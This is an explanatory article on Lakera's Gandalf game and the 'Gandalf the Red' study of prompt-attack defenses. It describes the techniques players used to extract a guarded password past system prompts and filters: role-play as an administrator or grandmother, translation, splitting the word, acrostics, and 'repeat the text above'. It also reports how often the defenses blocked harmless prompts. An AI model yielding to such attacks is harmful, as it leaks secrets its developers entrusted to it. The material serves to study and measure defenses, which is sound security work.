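# Lakera's Gandalf password game and the "Gandalf the Red" study of prompt-attack defenses

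## How the Gandalf game protects its password

Gandalf is a free browser game in which players try to get a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to reveal a password it has been instructed to keep secret. Lakera, an AI security company based in Zurich, released it in May 2023. Each level guards the password with a different defense. Players who work out the password type it into a separate box to move on to the next level. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) later used a randomized version of the game, with levels labelled A to D, in *Gandalf the Red* to measure how well such defenses work and how much they hinder ordinary users. They did this work at Lakera, which sells defenses of this kind.

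### Why a model gives up a secret

The password is in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. The prompt also contains an instruction to keep the password secret, which no access control enforces. In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Secure Developer, *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*, Lakera's chief executive, David Haber, explained that Lakera tells the model in plain English what the secret is and asks it not to reveal it to anyone.

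A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one stream of text. As Pfister and colleagues explain, nothing strictly separates the instructions from the material the model is supposed to work on, so a player can write a message that acts as a new instruction. If two instructions conflict, the model's training and the wording determine which one it follows.

A prompt attack is input written to make a language model depart from its developer's instructions. The more common name is "prompt injection", which Pfister and colleagues avoid because some authors use it only for indirect attacks. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides the text in material the model processes, such as a web page or a document it has to summarize. Haber's example was a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to delete the calendar, which takes effect when an AI assistant reads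 the invitation. In Gandalf's original levels, players type their attacks directly into the chat. Pfister and colleagues also distinguish an attack's payload from its trigger. The payload is what the attacker wants the model to do, and the trigger is the technique that makes the model more likely to do it, such as role-play or a cipher. In Gandalf, the payload hardly changes because every player wants the password, so attacks differ almost entirely in their triggers.

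Lakera's early explanation of the game, quoted in LowEndBox's *Have You Beaten the Gandalf AI Yet?*, compared prompt attacks to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data. Haber told The Secure Developer that the comparison is "not quite accurate". Database commands have a fixed grammar, so a programmer can mark off the data and send it separately, but ordinary language has no such boundary between commands and data. Haber preferred to compare a prompt attack to running arbitrary code on someone else's machine.

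Internal defenses against prompt attacks are part of the model's instructions or training, such as a stricter system prompt. External defenses separately check the user's input or the model's output and can block the reply. The original Gandalf relies mostly on external defenses, and its system prompt stays nearly the same from one level to the next.

### From a hackathon to a million players

The game began as an internal Lakera hackathon in April 2023. A "blue team" gave ChatGPT a password and spent the day building protections around it, while a "red team" tried to extract the password. Václav Volhejn, later a lead author on *Gandalf the Red*, designed the first version of the game, according to Lakera's *Gandalf Livestream* (2023). Lakera released the game to the public within weeks. Gandalf appeared on the technology forum Hacker News on May 11, 2023 and received 378 points, about twice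 the score of the next most popular post about Lakera, according to Plushcap's *Lakera on HN*.

In roughly the first 20 days, Lakera counted close to 9 million interactions from over 200,000 users, with peaks of more than 50 prompts a second. Later that year, Haber cited half a million players and 25 million attacks. When Lakera announced a redesign in July 2024, it reported over one million players and over 40 million prompts and password guesses (*Gandalf*, 2024). Pfister and colleagues gave the same round figures in 2025, so the actual totals were probably higher by then.

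### The seven original levels

Three things define each level of Gandalf: the system prompt, a guard on the player's input and a guard on the model's output. Lakera explained the levels in an article titled *You shall not pass*. The page is dated October 2023, but according to the text the game was released "about 20 days ago", and Plushcap lists a Hacker News post of the article from June 14, 2023, so the article describes the game roughly as its first players saw it.

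| Level | System prompt says to keep the secret | Input guard | Output guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None | None |
| 2 | Yes | None | None |
| 3 | Yes | None | Blocks replies that contain the password |
| 4 | Yes | LLM checker reads prompt and reply together | Same checker |
| 5 | Yes | Blocks the words "password" and "secret" | None |
| 6 | Yes | LLM checker looks for questions about the password | None |
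| 7 | Yes | LLM checker and word list | LLM checker and word list |

At level 1, a player only has to ask for the password. The instruction at level 2 blocks direct requests, but players can get around it by changing the framing slightly. In Lakera's examples, one player got the password by claiming to be the administrator and another by offering a wrong guess. The model replied that the guess was wrong, gave the correct password and asked the player not to share it. This kind of approach still worked in ITWeb's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026), in which a journalist passed level 2 by posing as a forgetful grandmother.

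Level 3 adds ordinary code that searches the model's reply for the password and blocks the reply if it finds it. This stops the administrator trick even though the model still reveals the password, because the player never sees the reply. But the filter only recognizes the password's exact string of letters, and a model can convey a word in many other ways.

Players can get past the filter by asking for the password in another language. If the password is DEBUTANTE, as it was at level 7, and a player asks for it in German, the model answers with DEBÜTANTIN. The filter searches for the nine letters of the English word in order, and the Ü doesn't match the U, so the reply goes through. The player then translates it back. Lakera considered looser matching, such as ignoring spaces, but concluded that it could never cover every possible encoding.

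Level 4 adds an LLM checker, a second call to a language model that judges whether the exchange leaks the password. It can recognize a password in pig latin, which the string search misses, and Lakera ranked the level among the hardest in the game. Players found two main ways around it. Some had the model describe the password's meaning. For UNDERGROUND, it wrote a few lines about a hidden place reached by digging, and the checker allowed them. Others asked for the first half of the word and then the second, which worked because the checker checks one exchange at a time and doesn't flag half a password as a leak.

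Level 5 drops the output check and instead tries to block the whole subject by rejecting any prompt that contains "password" or "secret". Lakera itself called this method naive. An abbreviation or a question in another language gets past the guard, and the model then outputs the full password because nothing checks its reply. A player who has beaten level 4 may well find level 5 easier, since the levels up to this point replace earlier defenses rather than adding to them.

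Level 6 replaces the two banned words with a language model that decides whether the prompt asks about the password in any way. This catches the question in German, but it missed a request for songs whose titles shared a word with the password and a request to repeat the text above. Most attacks that worked at level 4 also worked here. Lakera was surprised at how easily people beat the level and blamed a "very loose" classifier.

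Level 7 combines the defenses of levels 3, 4 and 6, so an attack has to get past all of them in the same exchange. The song request now fails because the output guard catches the reply. Acrostic poems, phonetic spellings and the German translation still succeeded in Lakera's examples. A string search can miss a translated password, but the two LLM checkers should have caught the German attack, since the player's request explicitly mentioned the password and the reply announced in German that it was giving the secret password. Lakera doesn't explain why they missed it. An LLM checker's verdicts can vary with the phrasing or from one run to the next.

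Lakera wrote in the same article that only 8% of users got past level 7. By July 2024, the company was reporting that almost 17% of players had reached level 8, a final bonus level that opens after level 7. Published solutions may explain some of the rise, or Lakera may have changed how it counted. Both percentages appear to include people who gave up several levels before level 7, so neither measures how often that level's defenses worked.

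### Early reception and the use of players' prompts

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, recommended the game on his blog in July 2023. In *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills*, he called it "a great teaching tool" and said he was stuck on level 7 (Schneier, 2023). Dozens of readers replied with their own solutions.

In *LLMs are insecure*, Anton Zhiyanov reported that one short prompt beat all seven levels, though it sometimes needed a few tries. The prompt made the model give out the password in pieces. He had worked it out in five minutes, with no expertise in security or machine learning, and he concluded that language models are "insecure by design". Several of Schneier's commenters had also found a single wording that beat every level, so the seven defenses clearly shared weaknesses. The game is weak evidence about language models in general, because its early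 levels are meant to be beaten. Zhiyanov's conclusion has stronger support in the fact that language models lack a boundary between commands and data, which Lakera's own researchers acknowledge.

Other players wondered who benefited most from the game. One of Schneier's commenters felt that "we're being socially engineered to teach an AI social engineering". Another replied by quoting Lakera's notice to players, which said that the company collected no personal data but might use "fully anonymized input" to improve Gandalf and for its work on AI safety. In *YOU TOO SHALL PASS*, a player who blogs as rachlllg called the game's release a "genius move" because the entire internet now worked as Lakera's red team for free.

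Lakera describes the arrangement to customers and investors in similar terms. Haber told The Secure Developer that defending against prompt attacks would be a "data-driven game", in which a company needs a steady supply of real attacks to learn from. In July 2024, when Lakera raised $20 million, he presented Gandalf as its unique advantage in tracking threats. Goldman (2024), in *Lakera snags $20 million*, reported the company's claim that the game's database grew by tens of thousands of "uniquely new attacks every day" and helped keep its software up to date. Lakera was receiving about 107,000 prompts a day on average, so it probably counted small variations as new attacks. The notice did disclose that Lakera would reuse what players typed, but "work on AI safety" understates the use of those prompts in a commercial product.

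Lakera has posted sets of Gandalf prompts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and Pfister and colleagues released 279,000 more from their trial. Earlier, Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs the Australian security consultancy Dvuln, found a Gandalf dashboard open to anyone on the web, according to a secondhand account, MultiPlatform.AI's *Security Oversight in Educational Chatbot Game Reveals Data Vulnerabilities*. The dashboard listed 18 million prompts, and O'Reilly said that some players had typed in personal details such as email addresses. Haber replied that it showed a small, anonymized subset for educational use, and Lakera took the server down. If O'Reilly was right about the addresses, removing names from accounts had not made the prompts anonymous, because the text itself could still identify some players.

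Lakera kept changing the bonus level's defenses, and by July 2023 players were complaining in the comments on Schneier's blog that the level refused harmless questions. Some wrote to it in English and were told that it could only speak English. One commenter said the model had become hard to use for anything else, and called this the "clear tradeoff" of the added security.

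## The 2024 randomized trial and its measures of security and usefulness

Pfister and colleagues built their study around the trade-off that Schneier's commenter had noticed. They criticized the way researchers usually evaluate defenses against prompt attacks for two reasons. First, many evaluations use a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker reads each refusal and changes the next prompt. Model providers already block many of the listed attacks, so a defense can score well while adding little protection. Second, evaluations often leave out the harm to legitimate users. If a test contains only attacks, a filter that rejects half of all harmless questions can still get an excellent score.

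Both complaints still apply. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks on AI agents, tested a filter called PIGuard that stopped every attack in a fixed set. But PIGuard and a second filter cut the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. The new attacks got past most of the defenses that had held against the fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defenses that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. This probably overstates the gap, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks only 40 vulnerable ones.

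The usual alternative to a list is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system and adjust as they go. Pfister and colleagues consider this the gold standard, but skilled people are expensive and automated attackers tend to produce similar attacks. Gandalf gave Lakera many human attackers who played for fun.

### Attackers, users and sessions

The paper's framework, D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), has three actors. A developer builds an application and adds a defense to it, and attackers and legitimate users send prompts to the application. Attackers and users both work in sessions, each consisting of all the prompts one person sends, in order, and the replies or refusals. In Gandalf, a session is one player's attempt at one level.

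D-SEC treats attackers and users as separate populations and uses a different rule for each. An attacker's session counts as blocked only if every attack in it fails, since a single success gives away the password. A user's session counts as blocked if the defense stops even one prompt. This leads to three formulas, in which P stands for probability:

- Attacker failure rate: AFR = P(the defense blocks every attack in an attacker's session)
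- Session completion rate: SCR = P(the defense blocks nothing in a user's session)
- Developer utility: V = (1 − λ) · AFR + λ · SCR

The researchers estimate AFR and SCR by counting the sessions that meet each condition and dividing by the total. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much usefulness matters compared with security.

A defense that blocks everything has an AFR of 1, the highest possible, and an SCR of 0, so its developer utility is 1 − λ. In a summary for lay readers, Pfister and colleagues wrote that such a system "might be secure, but it's not useful." With no defense, SCR is 1 and AFR is close to 0, so developer utility is about λ. If λ is 0.5, both extremes score about 0.5, while a defense that stops 80% of attackers and leaves 90% of users unblocked scores 0.85.

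The formula can still give a useless application a higher score than a working one. For the same defense, V is 0.8 + 0.1λ. An application that is switched off scores 1 − λ, which is higher whenever λ is below about 0.18. The formula also leaves out how many attackers and users there are. If only one visitor in 10,000 is an attacker, the developer has to allow for that when choosing λ.

SCR depends heavily on session length. A defense that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prompts interrupts 2% of one-prompt sessions but about 18% of ten-prompt sessions, assuming independent errors. SCR also misses harm that doesn't involve a block, such as a strict system prompt making the model's answers shorter or vaguer, so Pfister and colleagues also compared the length and content of defended replies with those of an undefended model. They also added a security measure, attacks per exploit, which is the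 average number of prompts that successful attackers needed. All successful attacks count as equally serious, which makes sense in a game with one password but wouldn't in most real applications.

### Levels, setups and models

Lakera ran the trial from October 1 to November 7, 2024, as a special mode of the public game. Players sent 279,675 prompts and made 59,535 password guesses. They averaged about 18 prompts and 2.3 levels per player.

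The trial had six levels. All six kept the original game's basic task, but the defenses were new versions, and the three C levels came in random order. In the general chatbot, they worked as follows:

| Level | Kind of defense | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| A: tutorial | None | The system prompt contains the password but no instruction to protect it |
| B: weak prompt | Internal | One sentence forbids the model to tell anyone the password |
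| C1: substring check | Internal and external | Level B, plus code that blocks prompts containing "password" or "secret" and replies containing the password |
| C2: LLM checker | Internal and external | Level B, plus an LLM checker that runs on the same model as the chatbot |
| C3: strong prompt | Internal | A long system prompt forbids hints, encodings and translations and gives examples of harmless and hostile requests |
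| D: combined | Internal and external | C1, C2 and C3 together, any of which can block the reply |

Each player also got one of three setups at random. The general setup was an open-ended chatbot like ChatGPT. The topic setup was a chatbot that, from level B on, was supposed to talk only about wizards. In the summarization setup, the application put the words "Summarize this:" before whatever the player typed, so the model was supposed to treat the text as a document and ignore any instructions in it. This imitates an indirect attack imperfectly, because players saw every summary and could adjust their next attempt, whereas someone who hides instructions in a web page may never see the model's response.

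Defenses with the same label differed between setups. In the summarization setup, C1 blocked prompts containing "summarize" or "summarizing" instead of "password" or "secret". In the topic setup, it blocked any prompt without the word "wizard", so a question about Merlin would fail unless it called him a wizard. The LLM checker in the topic setup made two calls, one to look for leaks and one to check that the reply stayed on topic. Differences in results between setups therefore reflect both the task and the filters Lakera wrote for it.

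The third random draw determined whether players faced OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was the oldest and least capable, and GPT-4o-mini was a newer model that the researchers believed to be smaller than GPT-4.

### What random assignment makes comparable

In the original game, everyone plays the levels in the same order. Players who reach level 7 have beaten six levels, so they are on average more skilled and practiced than players at level 1. A low pass rate at level 7 could be due to a strong defense, tired players or both, and a high one could mean that only experts were left.

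The trial removes much of this problem for C1, C2 and C3. It randomly selects which of them a player meets first, so no level always gets the beginners or the experienced players. It also assigns models to players at random, so keen players can't all choose the hardest one.

However, skill and patience affect who gets past level B. GPT-4o-mini was somewhat harder to beat there than the other two models, so the players who went on to face it in the C levels were probably more skilled or more patient. If C3 then stopped fewer of them, the cause might be the players and not the defense. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that they can only assess how much security each C level adds to level B. The C results apply to people who have already beaten a weak prompt, so they don't show how a random visitor would do.

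Some selection remains even within the C levels, because players saw a second or third C level only after beating the ones before it. Some players reached an easy level after beating a hard one, which probably makes the easy level look a little weaker than it is. Comparing only the first C level each player met would avoid this. The selection effect is much stronger at level D, which players reached only after beating all three C levels.

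### The password as proof of success

Many evaluations check whether the defense recognized the prompt as malicious rather than whether the attack worked. Recognition is easier to label, but a defense may catch crude attacks that would have failed anyway and miss a polite request that succeeds. Judging success directly is hard when the attacker's goal is vague, because someone has to decide whether a reply was harmful enough.

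An attack in Gandalf succeeds only if the player submits the correct password, however dangerous the attack looks. If a model reveals the password in a riddle or a cipher, the player decodes it and submits it, and the game records a success without needing a judge.

Failures are harder to interpret because a session ends when the player either enters the password or stops playing. Someone who gets bored after two prompts counts as a failed attacker, as does someone who gives up after a hundred or overlooks a password hidden in a reply. AFR therefore partly measures patience, and a determined attacker with something to gain would probably fail less often than these figures suggest. On the other hand, the game briefly described the kind of defense players faced, while real attackers often have to find this out for themselves.

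The success label also applies to the whole session, so it doesn't identify which prompt revealed the password. A player may have pieced the password together from several replies. For their later analyses, the researchers used the last prompt before a player succeeded or quit as the best single example of an attack.

### Stand-ins for legitimate users

Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so Pfister and colleagues used two collections of harmless prompts to represent legitimate users.

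The first, BasicUser, is a random sample of 1,000 prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations for training chatbots. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) created UltraChat by having one copy of ChatGPT play the user and another answer it. A language model therefore simulated the trial's "ordinary users". Real users make more typing errors, leave out context and ask about the application itself, all of which might set off a defense more often.

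The second collection, BorderlineUser, has 60 prompts that the researchers wrote to trigger the defenses. They include requests for advice on storing passwords safely, a sentence spelled backwards for a treasure hunt, and shaving instructions. Some are less obviously innocent, such as a request for ways to convince someone to reveal their passkey. With so few prompts, each one changes the result by almost two percentage points, and even a defense that blocks none of them could have a true error rate of about 6%.

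The researchers sent every prompt to every combination of level and model, but only in the general setup. They dropped prompts that the model refused even at level A, because Gandalf's defenses couldn't have caused those refusals. The model sometimes revealed the password openly in reply to a harmless prompt, and they didn't count blocking such a reply as an error. To find refusals, they searched the replies for stock phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot". This method misses refusals worded differently and replies that change the subject without saying so.

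These choices mean that AFR, one part of developer utility, comes from people who sent several prompts in a row and learned from the replies, while SCR, the other part, comes from single prompts, mostly written by a machine. The researchers say that their choice of user data was "somewhat arbitrary" and that developers should collect prompts from their own application. The trial has no usefulness scores for the summarizer or the wizard chatbot, so it can't show how much those narrower tasks hinder legitimate users.

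### Problems during the trial

Players could leave the trial for the original game at any time. Lakera first showed the trial to 1% of visitors, then to 10% and finally to everyone, but even then only about 30% of all prompts went to it. The people who stayed may not be typical of Gandalf's players. More seriously, players who were assigned a frustrating combination, such as the summarizer with a model that resisted their prompts, had more reason to leave, and whenever a player left a level unfinished, it counted as a success for the defense. Random assignment can't correct for this, because players left after they were assigned.

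The assignment odds also changed. At first, 60% of players got GPT-3.5 and only 10% got GPT-4. On October 23, after checking which combinations were short of data, the researchers cut GPT-3.5's share to 25% and raised GPT-4's to 37.5%. They also sent more players to the summarizer and the wizard chatbot. These changes don't bias comparisons between C levels for the same model and setup, but averages across models or setups mix early and late players in different proportions.

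Until October 21, the strong prompt at C3 in the general setup contained a second, wrong password, OCTOPODES, next to the real one. A player who got the model to reveal OCTOPODES had beaten the defense, but the game would have rejected the guess. Pfister and colleagues believe the effect was small, though they didn't investigate it. Any effect would have made C3 look stronger than it was, mainly for GPT-3.5, which most players faced in those weeks. A second bug affected the summarizer at levels B, C1 and C2, where the example inputs in the model's instructions were formatted slightly differently from the players' text.

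The researchers also spent more time on the strong prompt than on the LLM checker, so a better checker might have reversed the ranking. They warn readers not to conclude from the results that one type of defense is generally more secure than another.

Other discrepancies look like minor errors. The main text reports 36,286 sessions from 15,448 users, while the appendix reports 36,239 sessions from 15,402 users for the same number of prompts. The difference is too small to affect any result. The appendix also lists level D for the wizard chatbot as C1 plus C3, without the LLM checker, which is probably a typo. It also swaps the blocked and unblocked cases in an expanded version of the formula for V, but the scores in the paper fit the correct definition.

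### Lakera's interest and the released data

Lakera had a commercial interest in the outcome, and its chief executive was one of the paper's 26 authors. Pfister and colleagues' web page explaining the findings ends with an advertisement for Lakera Guard, a product that developers add to their applications. Evidence that system prompts can make a model less useful, and that several defenses work better than one, helps to sell it. In September 2025, the security company Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* described Gandalf as both a research tool and a commercial service for large companies.

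Pfister and colleagues released the attacks, the harmless prompts with the models' replies, and their analysis code, so outsiders can check Lakera's work. Before publishing the attacks, they searched them for personal details and removed 33 prompts, 25 of which contained email addresses. This makes O'Reilly's earlier claim that players had typed in such details more believable.

Outsiders can recalculate the results from these files, but repeating the trial with the same models is becoming impossible. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the trial's version of GPT-4 shut down in March 2026, and its version of GPT-3.5 was due to follow in October. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o-mini, the last of the three, on January 14, 2027.

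## What layered defenses stopped and what they cost legitimate users

In the general setup, an open-ended chatbot, 89.3% of players solved the undefended level A, most of them within two prompts. Of all players, 62.4% also got past the one-sentence instruction at level B. Pfister and colleagues report that 24.4% beat all three C levels and only 0.7% beat level D, which combines the three C defenses. The game assigned 18% to 33% of new players to the general setup, depending on the week, so the 0.7% is probably 20 to 36 people.

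These percentages count everyone who started the game, including people who quit long before level D. The attacker failure rate (AFR) covers only those who attempted a level:

| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B: weak prompt | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| C1: substring check | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| C2: LLM checker | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| C3: strong prompt | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
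| D: combined | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

### Differences between the C defenses

The strong prompt at C3 did best of the three with every model, although it is only a longer set of instructions. Players who beat it needed 28 to 35 prompts on average, compared with 4 to 7 at level B. Part of its lead may be due to the extra work that went into it and the stray wrong password of the first three weeks.

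The LLM checker at C2 did much worse than the researchers expected. C2 is level B with this checker added, yet with GPT-3.5 only 15% of attackers failed there, fewer than at level B. An extra check can't make a defense easier to beat, so the lower failure rate must come from the players, who had all beaten level B already. Successful attackers needed 4.4 prompts on average at C2 and 4.3 at level B, so the checker added almost no protection.

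Pfister and colleagues give two reasons why the checker missed attacks. It ran on the same model as the chatbot, so an attack that worked on one was likely to work on the other. Its instructions also included examples of leaks, and it recognized attacks that closely resembled them but often missed unfamiliar ones. Requests for partial information, such as a hint, worked especially well because the checker had to answer yes or no, and a hint is only a partial leak.

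Using the same model as chatbot and checker can't fully explain GPT-3.5's result, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 also checked their own replies, and their failure rates at C2 were 0.56 and 0.39. GPT-3.5 was probably a poor judge. The trial never paired a weak chatbot with a stronger checker, which would have shown how much of the problem came from using the same model twice.

GPT-4o-mini was harder to beat than GPT-4 at levels B, C1 and C2, but GPT-4 did slightly better at C3. Pfister and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, which they believe is larger, makes better use of long instructions with many examples, while GPT-4o-mini gets more out of short ones. This is a guess, since they couldn't inspect how either commercial model was trained. The comparison at the C levels is also skewed because level B was harder with GPT-4o-mini.

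### The difficulty of the combined level

Pfister and colleagues call level D the most challenging level and say that only 2.9% of people who played it in the general setup won. That figure equals 0.7% divided by 24.4%. But the attacker failure rates (AFRs) at level D imply that 19% of attackers won against GPT-3.5, none against GPT-4o-mini and 22% against GPT-4. With GPT-4, attackers failed less often at level D than at C3, which has the same strong prompt and no other checks.

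Selection explains why level D can look weaker than C3. Everyone at level D had already beaten C1, C2 and C3, while some players at C3 had beaten nothing harder than level B. For any one player, level D should be at least as hard as C3, since a reply has to get past the strong prompt and two further checks. The prompt counts support this, as winners at level D needed an average of 42 prompts with GPT-3.5 and 87 with GPT-4, compared with 28 and 34 at C3. The trial can't show how much harder level D would be for the average player, who never reached it.

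Neither selection nor the mix of models explains why the paper gives two different pass rates for the same level. The mix would produce an overall pass rate of 2.9% only if GPT-4o-mini accounted for about 85% of the attempts at level D. The game never gave that model to more than 37.5% of new players, and those players were less likely to get through the earlier levels.

The error is more likely in the 24.4%. Nobody can beat all three C levels without beating C3, where at most 18% of attackers succeeded. Even if everyone who passed level B had tried C3, no more than 11% of all players would have beaten it. The average number of levels solved also suggests that 24.4% is too high. If that share of players had beaten all three C levels, the average would be about 2.3, but the paper reports 1.95 for GPT-3.5, 1.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.73 for GPT-4.

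The 24.4% probably counts players who beat at least one C level. Based on the AFRs, slightly more than a quarter of all players would win at the first C level they met, before allowing for people who left between levels. If so, 2.9% is the share of those winners who went on to finish the game, and the pass rate at level D is closer to the one in five that the AFRs give for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pfister and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so this is an inference, but anyone could check it by counting players in the released data.

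### Harmless prompts that the defenses blocked

The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each defense blocked, both ordinary ones (BasicUser) and those that the researchers had written to trip the defenses (BorderlineUser):

| Model and prompts | B | C1 | C2 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 3.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
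| GPT-4, ordinary | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, borderline | 6.0 | 28.0 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, borderline | 0.0 | 23.7 | 1.7 | 11.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4, borderline | 1.8 | 26.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 26.3 |

With GPT-3.5, every defense blocked a noticeable share of ordinary prompts, and the combination blocked one in nine. Pfister and colleagues attribute this to the model being less able to distinguish harmless prompts from attacks. With the two better models, level D blocked about one ordinary prompt in 50, and the substring check accounted for nearly all of those blocks. The strong prompt, which did the most to stop attackers, blocked at most 0.2% of ordinary prompts.

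The borderline results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the prompts. Of the 60 borderline prompts, 14 contain "password" or "secret", the two words the substring check bans. One asks about secret friendships, and another asks how SSH keys compare with passwords. The check blocks these 14 whichever model is behind it. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers apparently kept 59 of the 60 prompts, and 14 out of 59 matches the 23.7% in the table. If they had written seven such prompts instead of 14, the rate would have been about half as high.

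Developers could therefore avoid most of this harm to legitimate users by dropping the two banned words. They might lose some security, since the substring check did stop more attackers than the weak prompt alone. But C1 also blocks replies that contain the password, and the trial doesn't show which half of the check stopped the attackers. Blocking replies also hurt legitimate users, because the passwords were ordinary English words such as IMPECCABLE, and a model sometimes used its password in a harmless answer without presenting it as a secret. The researchers counted these blocked answers as false positives. This may be why GPT-4 had more false positives at C1 than at level D, where the strong prompt made the model more careful with the word.

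Pfister and colleagues wrote in their lay summary that "many application defenses unintentionally hurt the user experience." For the newer models and ordinary prompts, the blocking rates support this only weakly, except for the substring check. The defenses would hurt users more in an application where people often ask about passwords. The researchers give the example of an IT support bot, which might receive many prompts like the borderline ones.

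### Changes in answers that were not refused

Pfister and colleagues also argue that defensive system prompts make a model less useful even when it answers. They compared replies to the same harmless prompts at level A, which was undefended, and at levels B and C3. GPT-4's median reply was 85% as long as the undefended one with the strong prompt and 98% as long with the weak prompt.

"Gandalf the Red" also measures how much the content changed, using cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity is close to 1 if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. GPT-4's median similarity was 0.96 with the weak prompt and 0.93 with the strong one.

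Both measures show that the answers changed, but not that they got worse. A shorter answer may leave out something the user needed, or just padding. The strong prompt includes a one-sentence example answer to a harmless question about when the light bulb was invented, and GPT-4 may have picked up the style as well as the rule. Two good answers to the same question can also differ in content, and a model's answers vary somewhat between runs even with the same prompt. The researchers compared levels B and C3 only with level A, so it's unclear how similar two undefended answers would have been.

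"Gandalf the Red" describes length and similarity as proxies and says the results suggest lower quality. Its abstract goes further and says such defenses "can degrade usability even without blocking requests". That is plausible, but showing it would require people to rate the answers without knowing which defense produced them.

### Which defenses caught which attacks

Layering defenses helps only if they catch different attacks. If C1, C2 and C3 all stopped the same prompts, level D would be no more secure than the best of them. The original trial couldn't test this directly, because each player sent a prompt to only one defense.

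The researchers therefore took the last prompt from every session at a C level, whether or not the player had won, and removed duplicates. They sent each prompt to level B and to all three C levels, using the same model and setup as before. They left out the summarizer because its refusals were hard to recognize, and dropped every prompt that level B blocked because they considered those attacks too simple.

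Of the remaining prompts, 87% were blocked by at least one of the three defenses, but only 14.5% were blocked by all three. For every model and setup that Pfister and colleagues tested, each defense caught some prompts that the other two missed. They conclude that combining different types of defenses makes an application more secure.

The general point is sound, but the experiment probably exaggerates how different the defenses are. Players adapted their prompts to the defense they faced. A winning prompt from C1 had usually got past C1 already, so it was unlikely that all three defenses would block it, and the player who wrote it had not had to get past the LLM checker or the strong prompt. Removing the prompts that level B blocked also lowered the overlap, since C1 and C2 both include level B's instruction. Some of the disagreement may be chance, because a model can refuse a prompt once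 and answer it the next time.

For the same reasons, the 87% doesn't predict how well the combined defenses would work against people trying to beat them. The researchers resend the prompts as a fixed list, and "Gandalf the Red" warns that fixed lists make defenses look stronger than they are. Players at the real level D could adapt to all three defenses at once, and about a fifth of those who faced GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 got past them.

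### Choosing a rule for combining them

Level D blocks a reply if any of its three defenses is triggered. A developer could instead require two or all three to be triggered, or let one particular defense block a reply on its own. Three defenses can produce eight combinations of results, and a rule either blocks or allows each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. Pfister and colleagues scored all of them, using the resent attacks to measure security and the borderline prompts to measure usefulness.

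Blocking on any objection gave a security of 0.87 and a usefulness of 0.62. Blocking only if all three objected gave 0.15 and 0.99. With equal weight on both (λ = 0.5), the first rule scores (0.87 + 0.62) / 2, or about 0.75, and the second scores 0.57. The best of the 256 rules scored 0.79. The table shows how the scores change as the developer puts more weight on usefulness:

| λ | Block if any objects | Block only if all object | Best rule |
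|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 (block everything) |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 (block if any objects) |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 (a rule in between) |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 (a rule in between) |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 (block nothing) |

Of the two simple rules, the strict one is better until λ reaches about 0.66, after which the lenient one is better. The rules in between block a reply for some combinations of objections but not for others. The preprint lists one combination twice in its rule for λ = 0.75, so it's unclear exactly which replies that rule would block.

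At λ = 0.5, the best rule scores only 0.04 better than blocking whenever any defense is triggered. Some of that lead is probably luck, because the researchers picked the rule from 256 candidates using the same prompts they scored it on, only 60 of which were harmless. They report no test on new prompts.

The choice of users matters much more. A usefulness of 0.62 means the strict rule blocked 38% of the borderline prompts. With GPT-4, the real level D blocked only 1.9% of ordinary prompts. If the strict rule had a usefulness of 0.98 and the lenient one 1.00, with the same security figures, the strict rule would be better until λ reached about 0.97. Almost any developer with ordinary users and a model like GPT-4 should then block whenever any filter goes off. The paper's finding that an intermediate rule is often best depends on users who keep setting off the filters.

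The 38% is also higher than the rate at the real level D, which blocked about a third of the borderline prompts across the three models. The experiment combined verdicts from three separately defended chatbots, each of which wrote its own reply and could refuse independently. Level D checks a single reply from one chatbot.

### Replies that neither refuse nor reveal

The layering experiment had no players to enter the password, so the researchers counted a reply as blocked if it contained a stock refusal phrase or if an external check had stopped it. They counted every other reply as a success for the attacker, even if it changed the subject or made up a harmless riddle.

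Pfister and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a stronger model that wasn't available when they designed the trial. More attacks went unblocked than with any of the older models, but many of GPT-4o's replies withheld the password without using any of the listed phrases, so the higher count didn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was less secure. They concluded that a reliable test would have to account for what a reply means.

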